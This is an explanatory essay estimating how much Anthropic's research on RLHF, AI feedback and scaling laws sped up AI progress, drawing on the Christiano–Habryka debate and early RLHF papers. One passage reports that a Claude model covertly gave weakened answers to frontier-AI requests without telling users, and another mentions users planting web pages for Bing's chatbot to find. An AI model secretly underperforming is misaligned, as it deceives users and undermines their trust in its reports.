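# Would AI's main training techniques have come without Anthropic? Estimating the speed-up from its research

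## What it means to say a technique would have come anyway

Anthropic is an American company that builds large language models, including those behind its chatbot, Claude. Former OpenAI researchers founded it in 2021. The founders and the colleagues they hired helped develop several methods that much of the AI industry now uses, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the use of AI models to judge other models' answers, and the scaling laws that help developers decide how large a model to train.

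Anthropic describes itself as a safety company and has written that it does not want to speed up AI. Critics say its research did so anyway. A common defence is that the research barely changed the pace, because somebody else would soon have done it.

The defence is that other laboratories already had the idea, or had a commercial reason to look for it, and that they had the staff and computers and would have acted before long. On this view, Anthropic's contribution is only the time between when the technique appeared and when a rival would have produced it. If that time is short, AI as a whole is hardly further along. People who argue this way call the technique overdetermined, meaning that several independent causes would each have brought it about, and they call the researchers replaceable.

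Any of these steps can fail. An idea can be published years before anyone spends money on it, and a lab with strong commercial reasons to improve its chatbot may choose a different method. The word "soon" matters most, because nearly any technique would be found eventually.

Some people take the defence further and conclude that the effect was zero. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF at OpenAI, published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in 2023. In the comments, one reader reasoned that if others would have built RLHF regardless, the safety researchers' work on it must have been neutral. The reply was that doing things sooner is, in most of science and engineering, "the main kind of effect that anything has". That seems right, so the remaining questions are how much sooner a technique arrived and how much the head start mattered.

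The defence also discounts the benefits of the work along with the harms, because if RLHF would have arrived anyway, so would whatever it did for safety. Another commenter under Christiano's essay complained that people defending RLHF research used to describe it as work that would probably not happen without them. Someone who claims a large benefit to safety and a negligible effect on speed needs a separate reason for each.

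### The techniques in brief

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing until it predicts the next word well, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can continue a passage but does not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to get a model to answer requests well. People have to write or choose good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model further until it produces similar ones. The model can only imitate these examples. Supervised fine-tuning was available to everyone, so it is the obvious substitute for RLHF. Any estimate of how much RLHF mattered therefore depends on how far a developer could have got with supervised fine-tuning alone.

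In RLHF, people look at two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Much of the method's appeal is that people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual form, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The developer then trains the language model, by trial and error, to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

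Training on AI feedback keeps this process but replaces the human judge with a model, which is cheaper and faster. In Constitutional AI, the version Anthropic published in December 2022, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles, then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers.

Scaling laws, a part of pretraining, are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. In the simplest form, the error L falls as a power of the computation C, L = a × C^(−α). If α is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%. This small improvement is predictable, so a developer can measure the curve on cheap runs and estimate what an expensive run will achieve before paying for it. Scaling laws therefore affect progress largely through decisions about spending.

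### What Anthropic said it would withhold

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) sorted the company's research into three classes. "Capabilities" meant work that makes AI systems better at any sort of task, including more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning algorithms. "Alignment capabilities" meant new training methods that make systems more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" meant checking whether those methods work. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

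RLHF and Constitutional AI counted as alignment capabilities, so the restriction did not apply to them. Anthropic noted that people in AI safety often argued over whether RLHF, which also makes money, was "really" safety research, and answered that it was. In the same document, it described feedback loops in which AI speeds up AI research, and gave as an early sign that Constitutional AI was reducing the company's dependence on human feedback. Anthropic could have followed the policy strictly and still sped up its rivals, because the policy never covered the techniques whose effect on the pace of AI people argue about most.

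The 2023 document was still on the company's website in July 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have withdrawn or formally renewed the policy. Its later statements are broadly consistent with the policy but extend the concern beyond papers. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* stated that the company publishes most of its longer-term safety research and wants other developers to adopt its safety practices, and it named Constitutional AI among the methods now in wide use. It also listed ways Anthropic might be speeding up other developers without publishing anything. Rivals can train their own models on Claude's outputs (distillation), which Anthropic's terms forbid. They can also benefit from leaks, or learn how to improve performance by studying the models. Anthropic's sales can attract investment to the whole field, and its orders for computing power can lead suppliers to build more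 of it. Anthropic called these effects "inherently difficult to quantify" and was unsure whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall.

By mid-2026 Anthropic was restricting what its models would do for other developers. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Claude Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry it apologised and promised to make the limits visible. In August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared stronger than its best existing one, though it was not slowing development broadly. Both decisions concern access to models, so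 they don't show what Anthropic now does with research results of the kind it said in 2023 that it would hold back.

### From an earlier date to a faster field

Technique speed-up is how much earlier a technique arrived than it would have without a given actor. If a laboratory publishes a method in January and the next one would have found it in September, the speed-up is eight months. Overall speed-up is how much earlier AI as a whole reaches a given level. It is usually far smaller, since one technique accounts for only part of the field's progress.

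Suppose the technique raises the pace of progress by 5%. Over the eight months from January to September, the field with the technique does 8 × 1.05 = 8.4 months' worth of work at the old pace. The field without it does 8. From September both have the technique and move at the same speed, so the lead stops growing. It stands at 0.4 months, or about 12 days. In general:

overall speed-up ≈ g × Δ

where g is the fractional gain in pace and Δ is the technique speed-up. (Strictly, the lagging field now also works 5% faster and covers the missing 0.4 months in 0.38. The correction is trivial here, though it grows with g.) The product gives these results for other values:

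| Gain in pace (g) | 3 months early | 8 months early | 24 months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 2 days | 7 days |
| 5% | 5 days | 12 days | 37 days |
| 20% | 18 days | 49 days | 146 days |

People can therefore agree on every date and still disagree about whether the speed-up was days or months, because they use different values for g. No one observes g directly, so estimating it requires a unit of AI progress and a guess at what developers would have used instead. The obvious case is supervised fine-tuning in place of RLHF. Ten techniques like the one in the example would add up to a speed-up of about four months, provided the eight-month lead was real for each.

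The date a technique would have arrived without the actor is also a guess, and an average can hide very different possible delays. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival would have followed three months later and a 20% chance that nobody would have for three years. The most likely delay is three months, but the expected delay is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 36 = 9.6 months. Someone who thinks a technique was "almost certainly" coming soon may still have to accept a large expected speed-up if the alternative was a long wait.

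The formula's main weakness is that it also holds everything else fixed. Investment is the clearest example, because a technique that turns a research model into a popular product brings in money that pays for unrelated work. If g measures only the technique's direct effect, it leaves this out. But the money, like the technique, might have come anyway. Christiano converted a 2–5% rise in total AI investment into a speed-up of one to two weeks. In the comments under his essay, he argued that one should ask how much investment moved forward and by how long, because investors would have noticed language models sooner or later.

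The effect of competition is harder to quantify. One company's success can bring new companies into the field or push a rival to release a product early, and those companies then make choices that the formula treats as fixed. The commenter who disagreed with Christiano about ChatGPT worried more about the number of companies drawn into the race than about timing.

If better AI makes AI research faster, a field that is 12 days ahead follows the same accelerating path 12 days early, so its lead in capability grows but its lead in time does not. If progress depends mainly on inputs that arrive by the calendar, such as new chip factories, the lead in time shrinks as the pace picks up. The total speed-up can be larger if later techniques depended on the first. If three later techniques all grew out of it, each added another 5%, and each came eight months early because of it, the total would be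 four times 0.4 months, or about seven weeks. Whether each later technique really had to wait for the first is a separate historical question.

### Evidence about dates

Nobody can rerun history without Anthropic, so we have to use rivals' work to estimate when a technique would have appeared without the company. That work falls into three kinds, depending on when the rivals did it and what they knew.

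A precursor is rival work published before the paper in question. It shows that the idea was available, and sometimes that the famous paper added less than its reputation suggests, but not that anyone was about to spend serious money on the idea. A long gap between a precursor and the paper that made the technique popular is evidence that the technique would not have come soon anyway.

A paper's twin is work on the same method, done around the same time by people who did not know of the paper. Twins are the best evidence available because they show what a rival did without help. If two groups reach the same method three months apart, removing the first group's work would delay the field by about three months, and removing the second's would cause roughly no delay.

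Two labs developing the same technique is stronger evidence that it would have come anyway if they worked independently. One commenter under Christiano's essay argued that RLHF was not overdetermined, because Anthropic was the only capabilities-focused lab besides OpenAI to have built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. The commenter didn't count Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI. When two labs share a founding team, their work is closer to one independent discovery than to two.

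A follow-on is later work that drew on the paper. Follow-ons are plentiful and easy to find through citations, and they measure diffusion, the spread of methods, models and know-how from one developer to others. They are weak evidence of what would have happened without the paper, because the people who did the later work had already read it. A rival that adopts a technique six months after publication may have been six months from finding it on its own, or three years, or may already have had a working version, and the adoption date doesn't show which.

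The published record probably also leaves out some independent discoveries of the same technique. A group that sees its result in someone else's paper may drop the project or rewrite it as an extension, and companies often keep working methods to themselves. The lack of a published second discovery is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a technique would otherwise have come much later, especially where the likeliest rivals are companies.

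### What one takes away

The answer also depends on what one imagines removing. If a single paper had never been published, the people who wrote it would still use the method in their products and take it with them when they changed jobs. Rivals would lack only the written account, so the delay would be the time they needed to learn the method another way or discover it themselves.

If Anthropic had never existed, its people would have worked somewhere else. Some of its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and produced similar work there, perhaps later and perhaps without publishing it. They might even have produced it earlier, with OpenAI's larger budget, in which case the technique speed-up would be negative. The field would certainly have lacked one competitor, along with the money it raised and the pressure it put on others.

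Supposing that Anthropic's founders had never worked in AI removes more than supposing they had never started the company, because it also removes their work before 2021. Anthropic credits members of its founding team with developing scaling laws in 2019 and leading the effort to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. A critic who counts GPT-3 against Anthropic and a defender who counts only papers with Anthropic's name on them are therefore estimating different quantities. The critic still has to estimate how much later the same choices would have been made, since OpenAI would have given those jobs to other people.

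## Early RLHF research at OpenAI: days or months of speed-up

The fullest attempt to estimate the speed-up in numbers concerns RLHF work that OpenAI did before Anthropic existed. Paul Christiano worked on RLHF there from 2017 to 2020 and ran the team for part of that time. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, initially managed him and persuaded him to train on real people's judgements straight away instead of trying the method on simulated feedback first. Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disputed his argument in the comments. Their estimates of the speed-up range from a few days to almost four months.

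### Christiano's case for a few days

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought imitation learning (supervised fine-tuning) worked nearly as well, and that developers had cruder fixes for the most obvious faults. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but expected more people to have a reason to develop it by then. His team had worked on it before it had much commercial value, and he thought somebody else would have worked on it once it became valuable.

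He also expected safety research to have small effects on general grounds, because safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and weren't trying to speed it up, and because each extra person working on the same problem at the same time adds less. He allowed that the details of a particular case could overturn this, but thought his critics had mostly not engaged with them.

He also thought that faster progress later would have canceled most of any gain from a delay. If developers had held RLHF back, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed.

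Long after publication, he added a footnote with figures he called wild guesses. He wrote that his involvement in RLHF and early language model training probably put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in 2017–2020, though not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

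The arithmetic is correct: four years are 1,461 days, so 0.2% is about 3 days and 0.4% is about 6. The ranking is also consistent with these percentages. If ten thousand people contributed to AI progress and each person's contribution was proportional to one divided by their rank, so that the tenth person did a tenth as much as the first, the person at rank 25 would account for about 0.4% of the total and the person at rank 50 for about 0.2%.

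But the footnote is about one man, not RLHF, and it expresses the effect as a percentage of progress in 2017–2020. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made RLHF famous, in November 2022. If the early research mattered mainly because of how investors and rivals reacted to ChatGPT, that percentage is a poor measure of its effect.

### Habryka's case for two to four months

Habryka argued that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He equated these effects with roughly $10 billion of added investment in AI capabilities, and later credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. He denied that the same thing would have happened anyway, because a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT without any rival except Anthropic building its own RLHF system. The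 gap was actually about two and a half years, which strengthens his argument.

Christiano disputed the first step. GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, was much more capable than GPT-3, and OpenAI had already begun training its models to follow instructions. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it to talk to ordinary users and made it easy to access, at a time when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought a ChatGPT trained only by imitating good dialogues would have had a very similar effect.

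He also found $10 billion implausible, so Habryka explained his estimate. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion. He guessed that this total could vary by about half depending on market conditions and on which products succeeded, and that products accounted for about half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. His $10 billion estimate was 8–20% of that amount, which he thought was a reasonable share for the most successful AI product to date. When a bank's analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half.

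Christiano was probably willing to accept the $10 billion figure because the definition of AI investment was so broad. It was 2–5% of the total, which he had estimated would speed up AI by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if the extra money lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that AI would have been one to four weeks slower if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

Habryka replied that this investment sped up AI more than the average AI investment. He weighted it three to five times as heavily because much of it would go to companies trying to build general AI, while most AI investment pays for applications. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and he expected new investment to attract more. His estimate was 8–16 weeks, which he described as not enormously far from Christiano's.

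### The inputs behind the gap

If progress rose in proportion to funding, an extra 2–5% for one year would speed it up by one to two and a half weeks. Christiano's figure for a single year was under a week, so he was assuming diminishing returns. Habryka's multiplier of three to five turns Christiano's one to two weeks into 3–10 weeks. Reaching 8–16 weeks takes roughly another doubling, which has to come from the race between companies and from investment attracting more investment.

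| Input | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Investment added by ChatGPT | $10 billion, if "AI investment" is broad | $10 billion |
| Share of 2023 AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Weight of that money against average AI spending | No extra weight | 3–5 times |
| Competition between companies | Probably matters more than the dates | Small chance of a very large effect |
| Would the money have come anyway? | Mostly, and soon | Much less certain |
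| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Applying the weight of three to five has the same effect as using a smaller total. If only a quarter of the $200–500 billion had any bearing on general AI, the relevant total would be $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of it. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was inflated and guessed that the major companies would invest around $50 billion between them in 2023. A smaller total makes the estimated speed-up larger, as long as the $10 billion figure is right. For example, $10 billion is 10% of a $100 billion total, which is worth about five weeks over one year if progress is proportional to investment.

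The estimate falls if some of the money would have come without ChatGPT. Christiano called this a huge correction, and he expected the public to have noticed what language models could do by the release of GPT-4, if not before. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If the $10 billion was a yearly flow that would otherwise have started then, ChatGPT added only about $2.9 billion. That is 0.6–1.5% of the year's investment, for a speed-up of two to five days. Habryka's multiplier raises that to between one and four weeks.

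So combining Habryka's weighting with Christiano's view of replaceability gives a result close to Christiano's own range. But this correction applies to the release of ChatGPT, not to RLHF, because OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF. Without RLHF, GPT-4's release might also have made less of an impression.

### How good the next-best method was

Both men saw that RLHF's own effect depended on how well a developer could have done without it, which Habryka called the likely crux. He thought RLHF was far more flexible than training on example dialogues, that good dialogues would have been much more laborious to write, and that a developer would have struggled to stop a supervised chatbot from saying controversial things. Christiano replied that OpenAI almost certainly did write example dialogues, that these give a developer finer control, and that earlier chatbots had trouble because their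 underlying models were so much weaker.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the most direct comparison. It describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 for following instructions, whose training data about 40 contractors helped to produce. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts, and used the resulting supervised model as a baseline. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on the rankings and used it to train the supervised model further.

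When contractors compared the two at the same size, they preferred the RLHF model's answer 73.4% of the time (±2 points). They preferred it to plain GPT-3's answer 85% of the time, and to the answer GPT-3 gave with a few worked examples in its prompt 71% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, ranked the models similarly.

The formula that turns scores into preferences gives a rough idea of how much each stage contributed. The RLHF model's 73.4% win rate against the supervised model corresponds to a lead of one point, and its 85% win rate against GPT-3 to a lead of about 1.7. If leads add, supervised fine-tuning accounted for 0.7 of the 1.7 points, or about 40% of the improvement over GPT-3, and RLHF for the other 60%. This estimate is crude, because the same method would rank GPT-3 with worked examples slightly above the supervised model,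 whereas Ouyang and colleagues ranked it below. The margins of error are wide enough to allow either order.

"Nearly as well" overstates the performance of a model that loses almost three comparisons in four. But a win rate measures how often people preferred an answer, not how much better it was, and the two methods had very different resources. Reinforcement learning on the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning used 4.9, and pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640. The RLHF model also had the benefit of those rankings. A company without RLHF could have used the same labour to produce more and better example answers, and the experiment doesn't show how well that would have worked.

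The choice of training examples made a large difference. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time, and both did worse than the supervised model that had learned from 13,000 prompts. The collections were weighted towards tasks that software can mark automatically, such as classification, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas. A rival relying on public data in 2022 would therefore have been further behind than one that paid people to write suitable answers.

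Christiano relied on a comparison of OpenAI's next models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI used RLHF only for the second. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Commenters added that OpenAI may also have used different data for the two models, so some of the improvement may not be due to RLHF.

According to one commenter, OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so the model had not only imitated people. This method uses human judgement without a reward model or reinforcement learning. A company that had never heard of RLHF could still have used it, which suggests that "imitation" understates what companies could have done without RLHF.

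Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested how little supervised fine-tuning a strong model needs. The team, most of them at Meta, trained LLaMA, a pretrained 65-billion-parameter model, on just 1,000 examples. They selected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the others themselves. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other companies' models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. The figure was 43% against GPT-4 and 46% against Claude.

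These results support Christiano's view, but they don't isolate the effect of the training method, because LIMA and text-davinci-003 were built on different pretrained models. The study also appeared six months after ChatGPT, when people already knew what a good chatbot answer looked like. It is still relevant to Habryka's point about labour. LIMA beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples, and in a smaller test the quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number. Zhou and colleagues called writing the examples laborious, but any company that can train a large language model could write a thousand of them.

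However, average quality may be the wrong test. One commenter guessed that RLHF makes only a modest difference to good answers and a bigger one to bad answers, and that companies decide whether to launch a product largely based on how badly it can behave. The InstructGPT results give this idea little support. On a standard test of toxic language, the supervised model was the least toxic, although contractors liked its answers least, possibly because they were very short. The RLHF model was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and it was much more toxic when the prompt asked for toxicity.

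LIMA's results point the other way. Its training data included only 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests. It responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive prompts it was tested on, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Few companies would release a chatbot like that. More examples would presumably have helped, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial products.

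Habryka thought the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was better evidence. Microsoft launched the chatbot, known as Sydney, in February 2023, and it soon became notorious for hostile replies. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what the next-best method produced, and he called the result economically unviable. He predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it.

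Another commenter accepted that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, but thought that supervised fine-tuning on good data could do much better. The commenter noted that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had used RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation and proposed a bet. Sydney also searched the web, where users were deliberately planting pages for it to find, a problem ChatGPT did not have. Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF because of this difference and because we can only guess how Microsoft trained it.

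None of this measures what impressed the public. One commenter suspected that a journalist or investor would have been about equally excited by a chatbot trained by imitation and cleverly prompted. Another had tried chatting with text-davinci-002, was unimpressed, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better the day it came out.

Habryka needs RLHF to account for at least half of ChatGPT's effect. The comparisons don't rule this out, but they make a smaller share look more likely, since a careful supervised model comes close on ordinary requests. His best remaining argument is that a company might not have dared to release such a model, and there the evidence is thin in both directions. Multiplying each man's estimate for ChatGPT by a range of shares gives the effect of RLHF through ChatGPT:

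| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | If ChatGPT was worth 1–4 weeks | If ChatGPT was worth 8–16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1–3 days | 6–11 days |
| 50% | 4–14 days | 4–8 weeks |
| 90% | 6–25 days | 7–14 weeks |

These figures compare a world with RLHF to one where nobody invented it. If someone else would have developed it a year later, the true effect is smaller.

### Whether others would have done it soon

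Christiano was very confident that RLHF would have happened anyway. If people had failed to adopt it, he expected the reason to be that cruder methods worked just as well. He pointed to John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought he would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman cared about safety himself and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. As evidence, Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations with no close ties to Christiano.

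Christiano's account of the project partly supports Habryka. Before 2017, he wrote, most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. His group published its first results that year, on simulated robots and Atari games. A language model prototype from mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up, and OpenAI completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. InstructGPT followed in 2022. Anyone could have read about the idea in those five years, so the long gap doesn't suggest that rivals were close behind. But RLHF may have had little commercial value until models reached the size of GPT-3, in which case rivals would have looked harder at it once they had models worth improving.

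*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, is the most direct reply to the argument that others would have done it anyway. Conjecture argued that markets become efficient only when enough well-informed people compete in them. Few researchers worked at the frontier of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one group could go unused for years.

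Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Conjecture, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and laboratories then began training their models to do it. This is good evidence that useful ideas can take years to be adopted, but weaker evidence about RLHF, which OpenAI had described in print in 2017. Laboratories already knew about RLHF, so the expected cost or benefit must have held them back, and both changed as models grew.

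Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large effects later, because progress is roughly exponential for a time. That depends largely on whether the gain is a one-time improvement or a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose that capability doubles every seven months and a new technique makes systems 5% better once. The field would then stay 15 days ahead of where it would have been, even as capability kept growing. If the technique instead made progress permanently 5% faster, the field would take about nine and a half years to reach a level that would otherwise have taken ten. Conjecture's concern is serious in the second case, but it gave no reason to think that RLHF had that kind of effect.

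Another objection disputes Christiano's claim that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field. In an online discussion in 2026, one participant accepted the claim for AI research overall but thought that people worried about safety were a much larger fraction of those who took general AI seriously. Those people helped start the companies now trying to build it. The participant expected much less acceleration from people joining the safety field today, because general AI has become a normal goal for large laboratories. A second participant replied that most newcomers are following fashion and will contribute fewer original ideas. If this objection is right, any estimate of the speed-up that leaves out the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic will be far too low.

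The objection matters because how replaceable someone is depends on how many others were ready to take their place. Imagine a field of 10,000 researchers in which only 400 are trying to build general AI, 150 of them because they worry about its dangers. Those 150 are 1.5% of the field but more than a third of the people likely to try the same things. If they all left, the other 250 would not quickly make up for it. Losing one researcher would matter less, so the objection counts against Christiano's general rule more than against his estimate of a few days.

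Christiano wrote that the big argument for a negative impact was about safety-minded people helping to train language models, not about RLHF, and he considered that the more interesting disagreement.

### Credits that add up to more than the whole

Christiano suspected that Habryka's method assigned too much influence overall. He listed other factors that had shaped AI investment, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's early decision not to scale up language models aggressively. If each got credit the way ChatGPT did, he argued, together they would explain far more than 100% of the variation in investment.

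He later withdrew part of this complaint. The sizes of independent effects can sum to much more than the standard deviation of the total, because some effects push it up while others push it down. If the standard deviation of AI investment is $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, since variances add and 100 × 10² = 100². The sizes of those effects sum to $1,000 billion. So ChatGPT could have had a $10 billion effect even if many other events had effects as large.

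The adding-up problem is harder to avoid when causes overlap. Suppose a technique sped up the field by 12 days, and either of two laboratories would have published it on the same date without the other. Each laboratory's counterfactual speed-up is then zero, so the two sum to zero even though the field is 12 days ahead. If the technique instead needed both laboratories, removing either would lose all 12 days, and the two speed-ups would sum to 24 days.

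The Shapley value, a rule from game theory that carries the name of the economist Lloyd Shapley, always divides exactly what there is to divide. One imagines the participants joining one at a time, notes how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. When either laboratory is enough, whichever joins first adds 12 days and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a share of one half:

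(12 + 0) / 2 = 6 days

When both are needed, the second to join adds all 12 days, and the average is again 6.

| | Counterfactual effect of A | Counterfactual effect of B | Sum | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either laboratory is enough | 0 days | 0 days | 0 days | 6 days |
| Both are needed | 12 days | 12 days | 24 days | 6 days |

Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, argued in a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that people should judge their impact by Shapley values instead of counterfactuals. The argument has some force for assigning responsibility for faster AI. A laboratory still did the work even if an equally quick rival would have replaced it, and it seems odd that two laboratories could each escape all blame by pointing at the other. Conjecture similarly warned that if every safety researcher reasoned that somebody else would do the work anyway, their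 small accelerations would quickly add up. In the example, A and B each see that abstaining alone would change nothing, so both publish, while an agreement to hold back would have avoided 12 days of speed-up.

But the counterfactual figure, not the Shapley value, is the right one for estimating how much later a technique would have arrived without one company. If A alone had held back, the field would have lost no time, even though A's Shapley value is 6 days. Christiano's ranking of himself among the top 100 people reads more like a share of the credit, while Habryka's 8–16 weeks is closer to a counterfactual, which may explain some of the gap between their numbers.

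Competing labs rarely publish a technique at the same time. Suppose lab A would publish it in January, lab B in April, and a third lab in December if neither A nor B did. A alone brings the technique forward by 11 months, and B alone by 8. When both work on it, A's counterfactual speed-up is 3 months and B's is zero. A's Shapley value is the average of 11 and 3, or 7 months, and B's is the average of 8 and 0, or 4 months. Together they equal the 11 months the field gained.

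The shares also depend on who counts as a separate participant. If a third laboratory could have published on the same date as A and B in the first example, each share would fall from a half to a third. If two of the three were one team that had split into two companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic partly were, one could fairly count them as one participant, and their joint share would be a half.

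## Anthropic's RLHF papers of 2021 and 2022

Anthropic published two papers on training assistants from human preferences before ChatGPT came out, one in December 2021 and one in April 2022. OpenAI had been publishing on the same method, RLHF, since 2019, and several of Anthropic's founders had worked on it there. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have brought RLHF forward just by describing it. Any speed-up has to come from what the company added, which included more efficient ways to train, evidence that the training did not damage large models, and a public dataset of about 160,000 human judgements.

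### Context distillation and preference-model pretraining

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues studied how far simple methods could go towards a general assistant. They trained language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Before each request, they placed a long prompt of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. A pretrained model tends to continue in the style of the preceding text, so these models answered much like that assistant.

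The prompt ran to about 4,600 words. At a typical 1.3 tokens (pieces of words) per word, it took up about 6,000 of the 8,192 tokens the models could read at once. That left little room for the conversation, and the model had to process the prompt again for every user. Context distillation trains the prompt's effect into the model so that the developer can drop the prompt. The developer runs the original model on ordinary text with the prompt in front and records the probability it gives to each possible next token. The developer then trains a copy to give the same probabilities without the prompt. If C is the prompt, X the text, p₀ the original model and p_θ the copy, the training minimises

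L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match.

Training the model on the prompt itself would have a different effect. Askell and colleagues gave the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with that list in its prompt predicts 64 next, whereas a model trained on the list gives such lists a higher probability but does not start its next text at 64. Distillation preserves the effect of having the text in the prompt. It lost little, as contractors preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

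The paper's other new technique, preference-model pretraining, was meant to reduce the need for costly human comparisons. The team first trained the preference model, Anthropic's name for the reward model, on millions of pairs of texts from public websites, and only then on comparisons of the team's own. Votes on Stack Exchange and Reddit show which of two contributions readers liked more, and a Wikipedia edit that was quickly reverted as vandalism is worse than the version it replaced. After this pretraining, the preference model needed fewer comparisons to learn a new task, even one as different as judging summaries. The benefit was clear with 500 comparisons for models above roughly a billion parameters, and smaller with 5,000.

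Discarding the rankings also helped. A model that learned only to label one text good and the other bad was more accurate on later tasks than one that learned to rank them, by about 5 percentage points after 500 comparisons and 2 points after 5,000. Askell and colleagues suggested that a model that has learned one website's ranking has to unlearn it before it can learn another.

Askell and colleagues also compared preference models with models trained to imitate good answers. The preference models were much better at picking out the better answer on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as summarising. The two did about equally well on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether code passes its tests. The researchers acknowledged that such comparisons might help people improve AI capabilities "without regard for safety", but published them because they thought making systems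 safer required understanding how those systems work.

### A chat assistant trained on weekly feedback

The December paper stopped short of reinforcement learning. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added it four months later. Crowd workers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter model, which offered two replies at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. The team collected the comparisons in three stages:

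| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), as scored by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | none |
| Total | 118,000 | 44,000 |

Anthropic's reinforcement learning closely followed OpenAI's earlier work but skipped the supervised stage that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Training started from the context-distilled model, so nobody had to write thousands of example answers first.

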